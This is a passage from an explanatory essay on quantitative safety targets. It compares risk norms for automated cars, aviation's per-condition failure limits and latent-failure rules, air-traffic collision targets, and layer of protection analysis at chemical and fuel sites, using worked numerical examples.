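The plan fails because it allows too many moderate injuries, although the other two classes are below their limits. If the rate of fast collisions stays the same, they cause 62 of the 300 moderate injuries allowed, which leaves 238 for slow collisions. Since 30% of slow collisions cause a moderate injury, the carmaker can allow at most 238/0.3 = 793 of them, or about 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Light injuries then fall to 585, little more than half their limit, but the carmaker still can't allow more slow collisions because they would push moderate injuries over the limit.

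Cutting fast collisions alone would not be enough, because the original 1,000 slow collisions already use up the whole moderate limit and the total has to be below it. But the carmaker can cut both kinds. Each fast collision prevented makes room for about two slow ones, because 0.62/0.3 is roughly 2.1. If engineers halve the fast collisions to 50, the carmaker can allow almost 897 slow ones. The better choice depends on which improvement is cheaper and on whether the carmaker wants to go further below the limit on deaths than it has to.

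Fixed frequencies can also make a safer car fail a safety goal. Suppose the carmaker adopts limits of 793 slow and 100 fast collisions as its safety goals, and engineers then improve the emergency braking so that every fast collision becomes a slow one. The car now has 893 slow collisions. It causes no deaths and only 268 moderate injuries, and its 625 light injuries are well within their limit, but it exceeds the safety goal for slow collisions. It makes sense to recalculate the goals, because the carmaker set out to limit harm in each severity class. Warg and colleagues allow different frequencies for different versions of a vehicle, as long as the limits for the severity classes stay the same.

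A set of frequencies can satisfy all the inequalities and still be unfair, as with the car whose few victims are all children.

### One limit for every cause

Once each goal has a frequency limit, engineers can use arithmetic instead of letter grades. The failure rates of all the elements that could violate a goal on their own must add up to less than that goal's limit, which deals with the problem of thousands of software elements inheriting grade A.

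Calculating with error rates also lets engineers count the contribution of backups that are only modestly reliable. Warg and colleagues consider a requirement that the car not overestimate the pedestrian-free area ahead. Several sensing systems might check the area, each with an error rate too high for even grade A. Their combined error rate can still be very low, provided that they don't make the same mistakes at the same time.

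Carmakers now split the causes of accidents between two standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian against a low sun. Under the norm, the frequency for pedestrian collisions includes both causes. Warg and colleagues argue that they can be combined because the intended function of a driverless car is to drive safely from A to B, which is safe by definition. An automatic emergency brake, by contrast, can cause an accident even when it meets its specification. With a pedestrian in front and a heavy truck close behind, there is no obvious way to specify a braking response that avoids both collisions. Defining the driverless car's function as safe driving determines what counts as a failure, but the car could still end up between the pedestrian and the truck.

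Software faults are harder to include in a single frequency than failures from wear. Engineers can measure how often worn parts fail, but a programming mistake causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur. Warg and colleagues say the existing ISO 26262 criteria for avoiding such mistakes would still apply as evidence, but do not explain how to convert good programming practice into failures per hour.

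### Whether the list of incidents is complete

Warg and colleagues consider completeness one of the norm's main advantages. An analyst can never be sure of having listed every hazard, but can divide all possible collisions by object and speed without leaving gaps. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) uses a generic category to cover all remaining "other" incidents. This is possible because accident types, unlike hazards, do not depend on how the car is built. The argument still requires the carmaker to specify and understand the conditions in which the car will drive.

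An "other incidents" row makes the list exhaustive by definition, but it gives no way to estimate how often those incidents will happen. Suppose the carmaker in the example adds the row and sets aside a tenth of each limit for it. The row gets 100 light injuries, 30 moderate injuries and one death per billion hours, and the maximum for slow collisions falls from 793 to 693. To find out whether unlisted incidents will stay within that tenth, the carmaker would have to count or simulate them, which is difficult when nobody knows what they are. Waiting for accidents would take too long, because at a rate of one death per billion hours, a fleet that drives 30 million hours a year would have such a death about once in 33 years.

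*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on structuring safety arguments for automated vehicles, distinguishes criteria for particular scenarios from global criteria, which carmakers assess with data from real operation. It calls for enough confidence that the remaining risk in unknown scenarios will not violate any of these criteria. The "other" row requires the same kind of evidence, which adding the row to the table does not provide.

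Warg and colleagues acknowledge that much of the complexity remains, but argue that scenario analysis belongs at the design stage, where engineers use it to work out how to meet the norm, not to set the safety goals. They contrast this with a proposal by Neurohr and colleagues (2020), in which experts tabulate hazardous scenarios and alternate between analysis and redesign until they judge the risk tolerable. That approach also accounts for how the car's behaviour affects risk, but its top-level requirements are only as complete as its tables.

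The reply is convincing as far as the requirements are concerned. If no analyst has thought of a person crouching behind a parked van to pick up a dropped phone, a car developed under ISO 26262 could lack a safety goal for that situation. Under the norm, hitting the person counts against the goal for pedestrian collisions whether or not anyone foresaw it. But the carmaker also has to show, before the car goes on sale, that the car will meet the goal. This requires evidence about situations nobody has listed, so the endless list that was a problem for the hazard analysis becomes a problem for testing.

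Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren accept that some risk from events that have never happened will always remain. They propose to limit it by studying crash statistics and by collecting data on how often pedestrians, animals and other hazards appear, which researchers can do without the finished car. They expect this to give a good bound on the probability of unseen events. That seems reasonable for hazards that human drivers also meet, such as a deer running into the road. Existing crash records are less useful for accidents peculiar to automated cars, such as those that happen when a car stops suddenly for a shadow.

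### Driving to stay within the norm

Since a car's driving affects its exposure, the car can also adjust its driving to keep within the limits. Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues developed this idea in 2021 and called it "precautionary safety". The car sets its speed according to what might happen as well as what is happening, so it may slow down on an empty street in case a pedestrian appears.

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* illustrates the method with limits for pedestrian collisions that draw on Swedish injury data. The car may hit a pedestrian at less than 10 km/h at most once in 100,000 hours. The limit becomes ten times stricter with each further 10 km/h, reaching one impact in a billion hours above 40 km/h. The assumed exposure is one pedestrian in the car's way per 100 hours on urban roads at 30 km/h, per 10,000 hours on urban roads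 at 70 km/h, and per ten million hours on highways at 100 km/h.

Suppose the car wants to drive at 60 km/h on an urban road where the normal speed is 70. Simulations of its emergency braking give a 5% chance that an encounter with a pedestrian ends in an impact at 10 to 20 km/h. The average time between such impacts is therefore

10,000 hours / 0.05 = 200,000 hours.

The norm requires at least 1,000,000 hours, so the car has to drive more slowly. To be allowed to drive at 70 km/h, it would need to reduce the chance of such an impact at that speed to 1%.

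This test is stricter than one based on the car's overall average. If the car spent a tenth of its time on such roads and had no impacts of this kind elsewhere, it would average one such impact every two million hours and meet the limit comfortably. Applying the limit to each type of road prevents a carmaker from using safe motorway driving to offset dangerous driving in towns.

Later work extends the method to several kinds of harm at once and to decisions made on the road. The poster *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs* by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues sets out the steps. The car combines what it perceives with statistics about hidden dangers and other people's behaviour to estimate the probability of each kind of accident if it continues as planned, and compares the results with the norm. It then adjusts its driving and its planned emergency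 response until the two fit together. The risk from a given kind of situation depends on how often the car gets into it, how likely something is to go wrong there, and how likely the car and other road users are then to avoid an accident.

The researchers tested the method in a simulation with a jaywalking pedestrian in front of the car and another vehicle behind it. Braking hard makes the car less likely to hit the pedestrian but more likely to be hit from behind. How hard the car planned to brake affected the highest speed at which it could still meet the norm. With no vehicle behind, the car could plan to brake harder and avoid jaywalkers more effectively.

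For example, suppose the norm allows a 2% chance of hitting a jaywalker and a 5% chance of a rear-end collision. At a given speed, with another vehicle behind, hard braking gives chances of 1% and 10%, and gentle braking gives 4% and 2%. Each option exceeds one of the limits, so the car must slow down before anyone steps into the road. If nothing is behind the car, only the jaywalker limit matters. Hard braking meets that limit, so the car can keep its speed.

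*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2026) presents a generalised version of the method, with a simulated case study of the same two dangers. It reports a safety benefit from using separate criteria for several levels of injury. A plausible explanation is that a limit on deaths alone would do little to discourage rear-end collisions, which injure people much more often than they kill them.

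Gyllenhammar's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Strategies for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), proposes allowing for uncertainty in the estimated probabilities, so that the car can assess its decisions even with limited data. On this basis, it concludes that the method can ensure that the car takes only decisions "known to fulfil" the norm. This is too strong, because the car can only check its decisions against its own estimates. If the statistics understate by a factor of five how often pedestrians appear, the car will approve speeds at which it hits them five times as often as it predicts.

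Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren are more cautious in their 2025 paper. The unsolved problems they list include extending the method to every type of incident and making it fast enough to run in a moving car. They also say that nobody yet knows how to build a perception system that reliably estimates its own uncertainty, especially one that uses machine learning. The method depends on such estimates, because a car that overestimates how well it can detect pedestrians will also overestimate how fast it can safely drive.

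## Equal shares in aviation

A carmaker using the quantitative risk norm has to add up the harm from all its incident types. British aviation regulators set out to do the same for aircraft in the 1960s, but stopped trying to calculate a total while certifying Concorde. Their successors set the same limit for every failure that could destroy an airliner, about one occurrence per billion flight hours, and don't require a total.

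### How regulators arrived at one in a billion

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on showing that aircraft systems are safe, gives the history. The British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems, as opposed to causes such as weather or pilot error. All systems together could therefore cause at most

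10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ severe accidents per flight hour.

At first this was a true risk budget. The standard for Concorde set no figure for any one catastrophic failure condition, but required all of them together to stay within 10⁻⁷. (A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures have on the aircraft, such as the loss of all cockpit displays in cloud.) The authority found that analysing every hazard to prove this was an "onerous and somewhat impractical task". It assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

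10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, reaches the same figure from a different accident rate. He starts from about four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s and attributes 10% of them to systems, which gives four per ten million hours. Regulators wanted an improvement, so they chose one per ten million. In the FAA's account, the same 10⁻⁷ keeps systems at their existing share of accidents. The starting rates differ by a factor of four, and the 10% and the 100 failure conditions are round guesses, so the result is a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

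*Normalized Average Probability*, an article on the engineering and mathematics website MathPages, explains that the limit allows each catastrophic failure condition at most a 1% chance of occurring in ten million flight hours.

### The severity ladder

Less serious failure conditions have looser limits.

| Class | Typical effect | Regulators' term | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ |
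| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few people seriously or fatally injured | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

Each step up in severity makes the limit 100 times stricter, compared with ten times in Junietz and colleagues' scheme for cars. The figure for minor conditions is only a reference, and manufacturers need not calculate it. The other limits are qualified by "on the order of", which the FAA interprets as allowing a calculated result of up to twice the limit for a major condition and up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one.

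The FAA counts two or more deaths as "multiple", so a failure that kills one passenger can have a limit 100 times looser than a failure that kills two. The limit is the same for any number of deaths from two up, whether the aircraft carries 20 people or 400. Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA refused in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that accompanies the guidance, because the change would have departed from long-standing practice and from the European definition.

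### Average probability per flight hour

The limits apply to a fleet-wide average, which the FAA defines as the number of times a failure condition is likely to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours they will fly. Engineers usually calculate the probability for a typical flight and divide it by the length of that flight.

Flight length can therefore determine whether a system meets the limit. In an example from MathPages, a system is dangerous only in the first half-hour of each flight, when it fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the probability of failure is 10⁻⁸ per flight. On an aircraft that makes ten-hour flights, the average is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which just meets the limit. If flights last two hours, the average is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which exceeds the limit, because the aircraft takes off five times as often in the same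 number of hours.

Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, if a failure matters only in one phase of flight, engineers must instead divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is. The example then gives 10⁻⁸ for both aircraft, so neither meets the limit. The FAA wants to prevent a long, uneventful cruise from lowering the calculated risk of a dangerous take-off. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* objects that aircraft with different routes can be compared only by dividing by the real flight length. The objection is sound for a risk budget, because a probability divided by an arbitrary hour is not a rate per hour flown. The FAA's version is a limit per flight, which may be worth having but can't be added to limits per flight hour.

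### Limits that nobody adds up

The rule requires that "each catastrophic failure condition" be extremely improbable. Engineers add the probabilities of the different combinations of failures that lead to the same condition, and the sum must be about 10⁻⁹ or less. They must also assess the systems together, since several minor failures at once can amount to a serious one. But they do not have to add up the probabilities of different catastrophic conditions, so the total probability depends on how many conditions there are.

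If 2,000 aircraft of one type each fly 50,000 hours, they fly 100 million hours in all. If every catastrophic condition is exactly at its limit, the totals are as follows.

| Catastrophic conditions | Total per flight hour | Expected accidents in 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
| 300 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 100 |

The FAA defines an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Each condition in the table fits that definition on its own, but 100 of them together would destroy ten aircraft. With 1,000 conditions, systems alone would cause as many accidents as all causes combined did in the British starting figure. If the FAA accepted three times the limit for every condition, about 330 conditions would cause that many accidents.

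The number of conditions depends partly on how engineers describe them. Vincent notes that few conditions are catastrophic at the level of the whole aircraft, such as unrecoverable loss of control. If engineers treat loss of control as one condition, all its causes share a limit of 10⁻⁹. If they split it into ten conditions, one for each system that could cause it, the total allowance grows to 10⁻⁸ for the same aircraft. Under the quantitative risk norm, splitting an incident type doesn't increase a carmaker's total allowance, because the limit for the severity class stays the same.

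The usual reply is that most conditions fall well below the limit. This is plausible, because designers have to provide backups for critical systems, and backups often achieve more than the rule requires. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the probability that both fail on the same one-hour flight is only 10⁻¹⁰. If 50 of an aircraft's 1,000 catastrophic conditions are at the limit and the other 950 are at a hundredth of it, the total is 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is within the original budget.

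But a manufacturer can't know this without adding up the risks. Much of the work is already done, since the FAA expects a detailed safety analysis of nearly every catastrophic condition. The sum would still be incomplete, because engineers may assess simple, familiar systems by judgement instead of calculating a number.

The FAA defends the figures on other grounds. It writes that they are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them since Concorde because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence for the whole approach to designing conventional airliners, including backups and engineering judgement, but not for 10⁻⁹ in particular. It is weaker evidence for new kinds of aircraft. Vincent reported in 2021 that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) planned to apply the same 10⁻⁹ to electric air taxis over cities, and complained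 that nobody systematically checks the assumptions in a safety assessment over an aircraft's working life.

The limits also cover only part of what can go wrong. The FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on mistakes by crew and mechanics, so engineers assume that people will carry out a reasonable task correctly once specialists have reviewed it. Sabotage is outside the analysis, and separate rules govern burst engine rotors and jammed flight controls. For design errors in complex systems, manufacturers rely on a disciplined development process instead of a failure rate. Nor is a calculated 10⁻⁹ sufficient if experience shows that the failure happens. (Whether anyone could confirm such a figure by testing is a separate problem.)

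### No single failure, however unlikely

A single failure must also not cause a catastrophic condition. Engineers have to assume that any one part will fail, even if they calculate that it would fail only once in a trillion hours. Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, single failures already could not "in general" be treated as extremely improbable, and the 2024 rule added the ban to the regulation.

A single failure includes any set of failures that engineers can't show to be independent. If the pipes of three hydraulic systems run through the same compartment and a fire there could cut them all, the loss of all three systems counts as a single failure. Engineers therefore can't multiply the probabilities of such failures as if they were independent.

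The exceptions are narrow. Engineers may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not happen, but they may not base that conclusion on a probability calculation. The FAA may also accept a single failure that is catastrophic only in combination with extremely rare weather or operating conditions.

Manufacturers contested the principle in a related new rule on how system failures affect an aircraft's structure. Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator wanted the rule to exclude single failures shown to be extremely improbable, while Boeing agreed with the FAA that probability should not matter. The FAA kept these failures in the rule because it judged that excluding them would reduce safety. The ban can force a manufacturer to reject a part that is reliable enough, but it lets engineers work with failure rates they can observe. A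 part that fails once in 100,000 hours will fail about ten times in a million hours of service, whereas at a claimed rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour there would be no failures to count.

### Hidden failures

The largest change in 2024 concerned latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. If a backup valve sticks, for example, the aircraft may fly for months with only the main valve to prevent an accident. The FAA acknowledged that its earlier rules allowed designs in which a latent failure and one more failure could cause a catastrophe, and that such failures had contributed to accidents and incidents.

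An average can hide this danger. Suppose one flight in 100,000 has a latent failure, and a second failure, with a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, would then destroy the aircraft. The average rate of disaster is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit. But passengers on a ten-hour flight with the latent failure face a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. The automated-driving researchers dealt with a similar problem by applying their limits to each type of road.

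Under the new rule, manufacturers must eliminate serious latent failures where practical, and otherwise keep the time they can go unnoticed to a minimum. They are exempt if the system would meet its limits even with the latent failure already present. For catastrophes that take only two failures, where either could stay hidden for more than one flight, there are three further requirements:

- The manufacturer must show that adding more protection is impractical.
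- Once the latent failure is present, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be about 10⁻⁵ per hour or less.
- For each active failure, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it must add up to no more than one in 1,000.

The third requirement limits the combined probability of latent failures to one in 1,000, and the FAA gives an example of a design that violates it. A latent failure occurs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours. The probability that it is present reaches 4 × 10⁻³ by the time of the check. The second failure occurs at 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the combined rate is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below the overall limit. The design still fails because the latent failure's probability reaches four in 1,000. Checking every 250 hours would fix it. The rule also makes such checks mandatory maintenance where the safety case depends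 on them.

The FAA had proposed applying the limit of one in 1,000 to all serious latent failures. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even if three or four other failures had to follow before anything happened. The FAA moved that broader limit into its guidance, as one acceptable way for a manufacturer to show that such failures don't stay hidden for long.

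According to MathPages, the FAA also introduced an error into the formula for averaging latent failures when it rewrote the guidance after public consultation. The European version adds up the probability that the failure is present on each flight and divides the sum by the number of flights. The published American formula divides the probability for one unspecified flight by the number of flights. Suppose a latent failure has a one in 100,000 chance of arising on each flight, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 flights. It is present on 0.5% of flights on average. Applying the American formula to the last flight before the check gives 0.001%, which is 500 times too low. The criticism is correct, but manufacturers can still propose the older calculation because the guidance is not binding.

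### Dividing the risk of collision

Air traffic agencies, by contrast, add up the risk of collisions between aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, calls its limit a target level of safety. For mid-air collisions en route, the target is 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour "per dimension", according to *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a guide to setting such targets. Aircraft can lose separation in three dimensions (vertically, sideways or along the route), so the three targets add up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

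The vertical target is split further between technical and operational risk in the airspace from about 29,000 to 41,000 feet, where suitably equipped aircraft may fly 1,000 feet apart vertically. Technical risk comes from imprecise altimeters and height-keeping equipment, and must not exceed half the target, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. Operational risk comes from errors such as a pilot flying at the wrong level or a controller failing to pass on a change. Operational risk has no separate limit, but the two together must stay below 5 × 10⁻⁹.

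ICAO has published estimates for Japanese airspace in 2025. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024) covers Australia and some of its neighbours in 2023. The table gives both in units of 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour.

| Vertical collision risk | Limit | Japan, 2025 | Australia and neighbours, 2023 |
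|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Operational | None | 2.86 | 1.41 |
| Total | 5.0 | 3.21 | 1.51 |

Japan's operational risk is more than half the total target, so it would have failed if the target had been strictly split in half. It passes because equipment risk is only a seventh of its share and operational errors may use the rest of that share. With about 1.9 million flight hours a year in that airspace, the estimated total risk is equivalent to one fatal accident in roughly 165 years.

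Adding the risks is easier here than for an aircraft's systems because the sum has two terms, both concern the same kind of accident, and the agencies can update them every year from real traffic. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) explains that ICAO requires regional agencies to monitor operational errors as well as average risk. When African states planned to introduce the 1,000-foot spacing, an initial assessment for ICAO found that the total risk would exceed the target without major improvements in the airspace.

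These targets are not a complete budget for air traffic. *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application* points to many gaps and inconsistencies once runway collisions, flights into the ground and other phases of flight are included. European states have a broader target of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for air traffic management. According to *Quantitative Safety Levels*, the states and their air traffic services use it to set their own targets.

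Planners also use the collision target to test new ideas. *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry* examines whether aircraft could fly 500 feet apart vertically if they measured their height by satellite instead of air pressure. On technical grounds, the spacing could in theory meet the target by a small margin. In Japan, however, operational errors already account for almost nine-tenths of the estimated risk, and a better altimeter would not prevent errors such as a pilot flying at the wrong level.

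## Turning one scenario's share into required protection

Aviation regulators give designers a limit for each failure condition. The operator of a chemical plant usually has to set its own limit for each accident scenario, such as a tank overflowing and catching fire, and then work out how reliable the safeguards must be. BMW's engineers took a similar approach for a car that drives itself in traffic jams.

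### Layer of protection analysis

Many process engineers use layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. According to *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), the Center for Chemical Process Safety developed it in the 1990s with Dow and other companies. Some companies wanted to know how reliable their automatic shutdown systems had to be, while others wanted a quick way to pick out the scenarios that needed a full risk study.

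The analyst multiplies along the chain of events as usual, but includes two more kinds of probability besides those for the barriers:

frequency of harm = initiating frequency × P(enabling condition) × P(each barrier fails) × P(each conditional modifier)

An enabling condition must be true for the event to cause a release. For example, a stuck gauge can make a tank overflow only while someone is filling the tank. Conditional modifiers determine whether a release hurts anyone, such as whether it ignites and whether a person is nearby. If the scenario's calculated frequency is above its target, the analyst divides the target by that frequency to get the highest failure probability that one more barrier may have.

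Suppose a company limits a worker's risk of death to 10⁻⁴ a year and expects ten scenarios to threaten that worker. Equal shares give each scenario 10⁻⁵. In one of them, a reactor loses its cooling once in ten years. An operator should respond to an alarm, but fails to do so 10% of the time. The reactor then explodes and kills the worker, who is close to it 10% of the time. The frequency of death is

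0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ per year,

which is 100 times the target. The company therefore needs another barrier, such as an automatic shutdown, that fails at most 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻³ = 0.01 of the time.

The company could also move the worker's desk. If the worker were near the reactor only 1% of the time, the shutdown system could fail as often as once in ten demands. But the 10% may be too low, because people tend to walk over to malfunctioning equipment. If the worker always went to look at an overheating reactor, the shutdown system could fail no more than once in 1,000 demands.

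A safeguard counts as a barrier only if it is effective in preventing the accident, independent of the initiating event and of the other barriers, and auditable. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), guidance that the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, wrote with industry and trade unions, sets these conditions.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers grade automatic safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The levels come from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. Process companies use a version of it called IEC 61511. The table gives the range for each level.

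| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column is for functions that have to act less than once a year, such as the reactor's shutdown system. The right-hand column is for functions that act more often or all the time, such as a car's steering.

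The reactor's shutdown system needs a failure probability of 0.01, on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Ordering "a SIL 1 shutdown system" would not be enough, because a system that fails once in 12 demands is also SIL 1. The engineer has to specify the 0.01 as well, or ask for SIL 2.

Werling and colleagues explain that the levels exist partly because engineers have no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. Standards instead prescribe development methods that have worked in past projects, and require more rigorous methods at higher levels. The failure probability for software is therefore the one engineers expect methods of a given rigor to achieve.

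The standard also limits how much an analyst may rely on ordinary control equipment. Unless a company builds and manages its control system to IEC 61511, the analyst must assume at least one dangerous failure every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, even if the system's record is better. When such a system serves as a barrier, the analyst may assume it reduces the accident frequency by a factor of ten at most.

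### From a whole site to one scenario

British risk limits cover all the risks to a person or everything that can go wrong at a site, while a layer of protection analysis covers one scenario. Companies usually divide the limit by ten to get a target for one scenario, according to *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018). The reasoning is that a site may have about ten major accident scenarios of similar size.

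For an individual worker, Stanley and colleagues divide the Executive's upper limit of 10⁻³ a year by ten to get 10⁻⁴ for one scenario. Their target is the logarithmic midpoint between this figure and the lower limit of 10⁻⁶, which is 10⁻⁵, the same as in the reactor example. They don't divide the lower limit by ten, although it also covers all of a worker's risks. Dividing both limits would give a target of about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

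For accidents that could kill several people, they start from the Executive's F-N lines. Nicholls and Smith (2020), in *Confusion over Risk Criteria*, use the same lines to set limits on expected deaths. The risk from a whole site becomes intolerable at 10⁻² deaths a year and broadly acceptable at 10⁻⁴. The limits for one scenario are a tenth of these, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵. Stanley and colleagues suggest that existing sites aim for the middle of the range and new sites for the bottom. The Executive's guidance has its own table of the frequencies below which a single scenario is broadly acceptable.

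| Deaths in the accident | Executive: broadly acceptable below | Stanley and colleagues: existing site | Stanley and colleagues: new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ per year | 10⁻⁴ per year | 10⁻⁵ per year |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |

Companies typically use 10⁻⁴ a year for a single death, according to the Process Improvement Institute's *Tolerable risk criteria or TMEL*. The institute, a consultancy, finds it difficult to give a statistical basis for this figure.

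The figure of ten scenarios is a round guess, like aviation's 100 failure conditions. An existing site with 40 scenarios, each killing one person at the target rate of 10⁻⁴ a year, would have an expected 4 × 10⁻³ deaths a year, four times what the rule intends. A site with three scenarios would install more protection than the total acceptable risk requires. Stanley and colleagues concede that the rule will often be wrong, but defend it as a fair approximation because most risk assessments contain cautious assumptions. That defence is weak for a large site, which could count its scenarios and divide the total acceptable risk by the actual number. The Executive's guidance partly covers this case, saying that a site with ten or more large petrol tanks may need a separate assessment of their combined risk.

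Analysts also confuse the risk to one person with the risk that anyone dies. Suppose six operators take equal turns in a control room that always has one person in it, and an explosion would kill whoever is on shift. If explosions occur at 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year, each operator's risk is 10⁻⁵ a year, but the risk that somebody dies is 6 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst who compares one operator's risk with a target for any death allows explosions six times as often as the target permits.

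The group with the most deaths may not have the highest risk per person. Stanley and colleagues describe an accident that kills six operators and four maintenance technicians. If the site employs 30 operators and eight technicians, the accident gives each operator a 20% chance of dying and each technician a 50% chance.

### Adding up the causes of one accident

A scenario can start in several ways, and its target has to cover all of them. Chambers, who works for the Executive, shows this with an invented petrol terminal that fills a tank from ships 50 times a year. An overflow could create a vapour cloud that drifts off the site and explodes, so the target is a strict 10⁻⁷ a year.

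For each cause, Chambers multiplies the frequency by 0.8 for delayed ignition, by 0.03 for calm weather (wind would disperse the cloud) and by 1 for someone being in the area. The terminal already has an alarm, a second operator who checks the level, and an automatic cut-off, and each of them fails 10% of the time. The alarm doesn't count when the level gauge has stuck, because it gets its reading from that gauge.

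| Cause of the overflow | Times per year | Explosions per year with existing barriers | Failure probability allowed for a new barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge sticks or reads low during filling | 0.014 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.030 |
| Operator opens the valves to the wrong tank | 0.25 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.017 |
| Operator miscalculates the free space | 0.25 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.017 |
| Ship sends too much petrol | 0.25 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.017 |
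| Tank valve fails open during filling | 0.003 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.15 |
| All causes | 0.77 | 21.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0046 |

An analyst who studied each cause separately and designed for the worst one would choose a SIL 1 barrier with a failure probability of 0.017. The explosion frequency would then be about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ a year, almost four times the target. Adding the causes' frequencies first shows that the terminal needs a SIL 2 barrier with a failure probability of at most 0.0046. Chambers reports seeing many studies that took one cause from a hazard list and never looked for others.

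### What reviewers found after Buncefield

Chambers's example resembles the December 2005 accident at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where a petrol tank overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded. The fire burned for several days. The Executive's guidance says that analysts before Buncefield would probably have expected a smaller fire that killed one person at most.

The Executive then asked 15 similar sites for layer of protection analyses of their tanks. *The Buncefield (U.K.) Fire and Explosion* (2009) reports that the sites interpreted the method very differently. Some did not follow IEC 61511, and others made "remarkable claims" for conditional modifiers. Companies had also overlooked initiating events, so they may have underestimated how often they would need their barriers. *The "original" LOPA*, in the French technical reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur,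 adds that the Executive's report raised doubts about how well the data represented the sites.

The Executive published its guidance in 2009 and asked the 50 British sites with large petrol tanks for new studies. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes what the Executive's reviewers found in this second round.

One study relied on two operators to measure the level in a tank. It assumed that each made a mistake once in 1,000 times, and multiplied the two figures to get a one in a million chance that both would. But colleagues at the same site influence each other, so a second check may add little. If the second operator missed half of the first one's mistakes, the chance would be one in 2,000, which is 500 times as high. The one in 1,000 figure was also doubtful. The Executive's specialists consider it a very low error rate that needs strong evidence,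 and the study had taken it from a general table of unknown origin in the standard. When it came to another company's error rates, an engineer there could say only that the company had always used them.

Some analysts counted an alarm as a barrier against the failure of a gauge, even though that gauge triggers the alarm. Others described the alarm but not how anyone would respond to it or stop the flow of petrol. For the chance of ignition, several used data on blowouts at offshore oil platforms, which have little bearing on a flat cloud of petrol vapour spreading across a depot.

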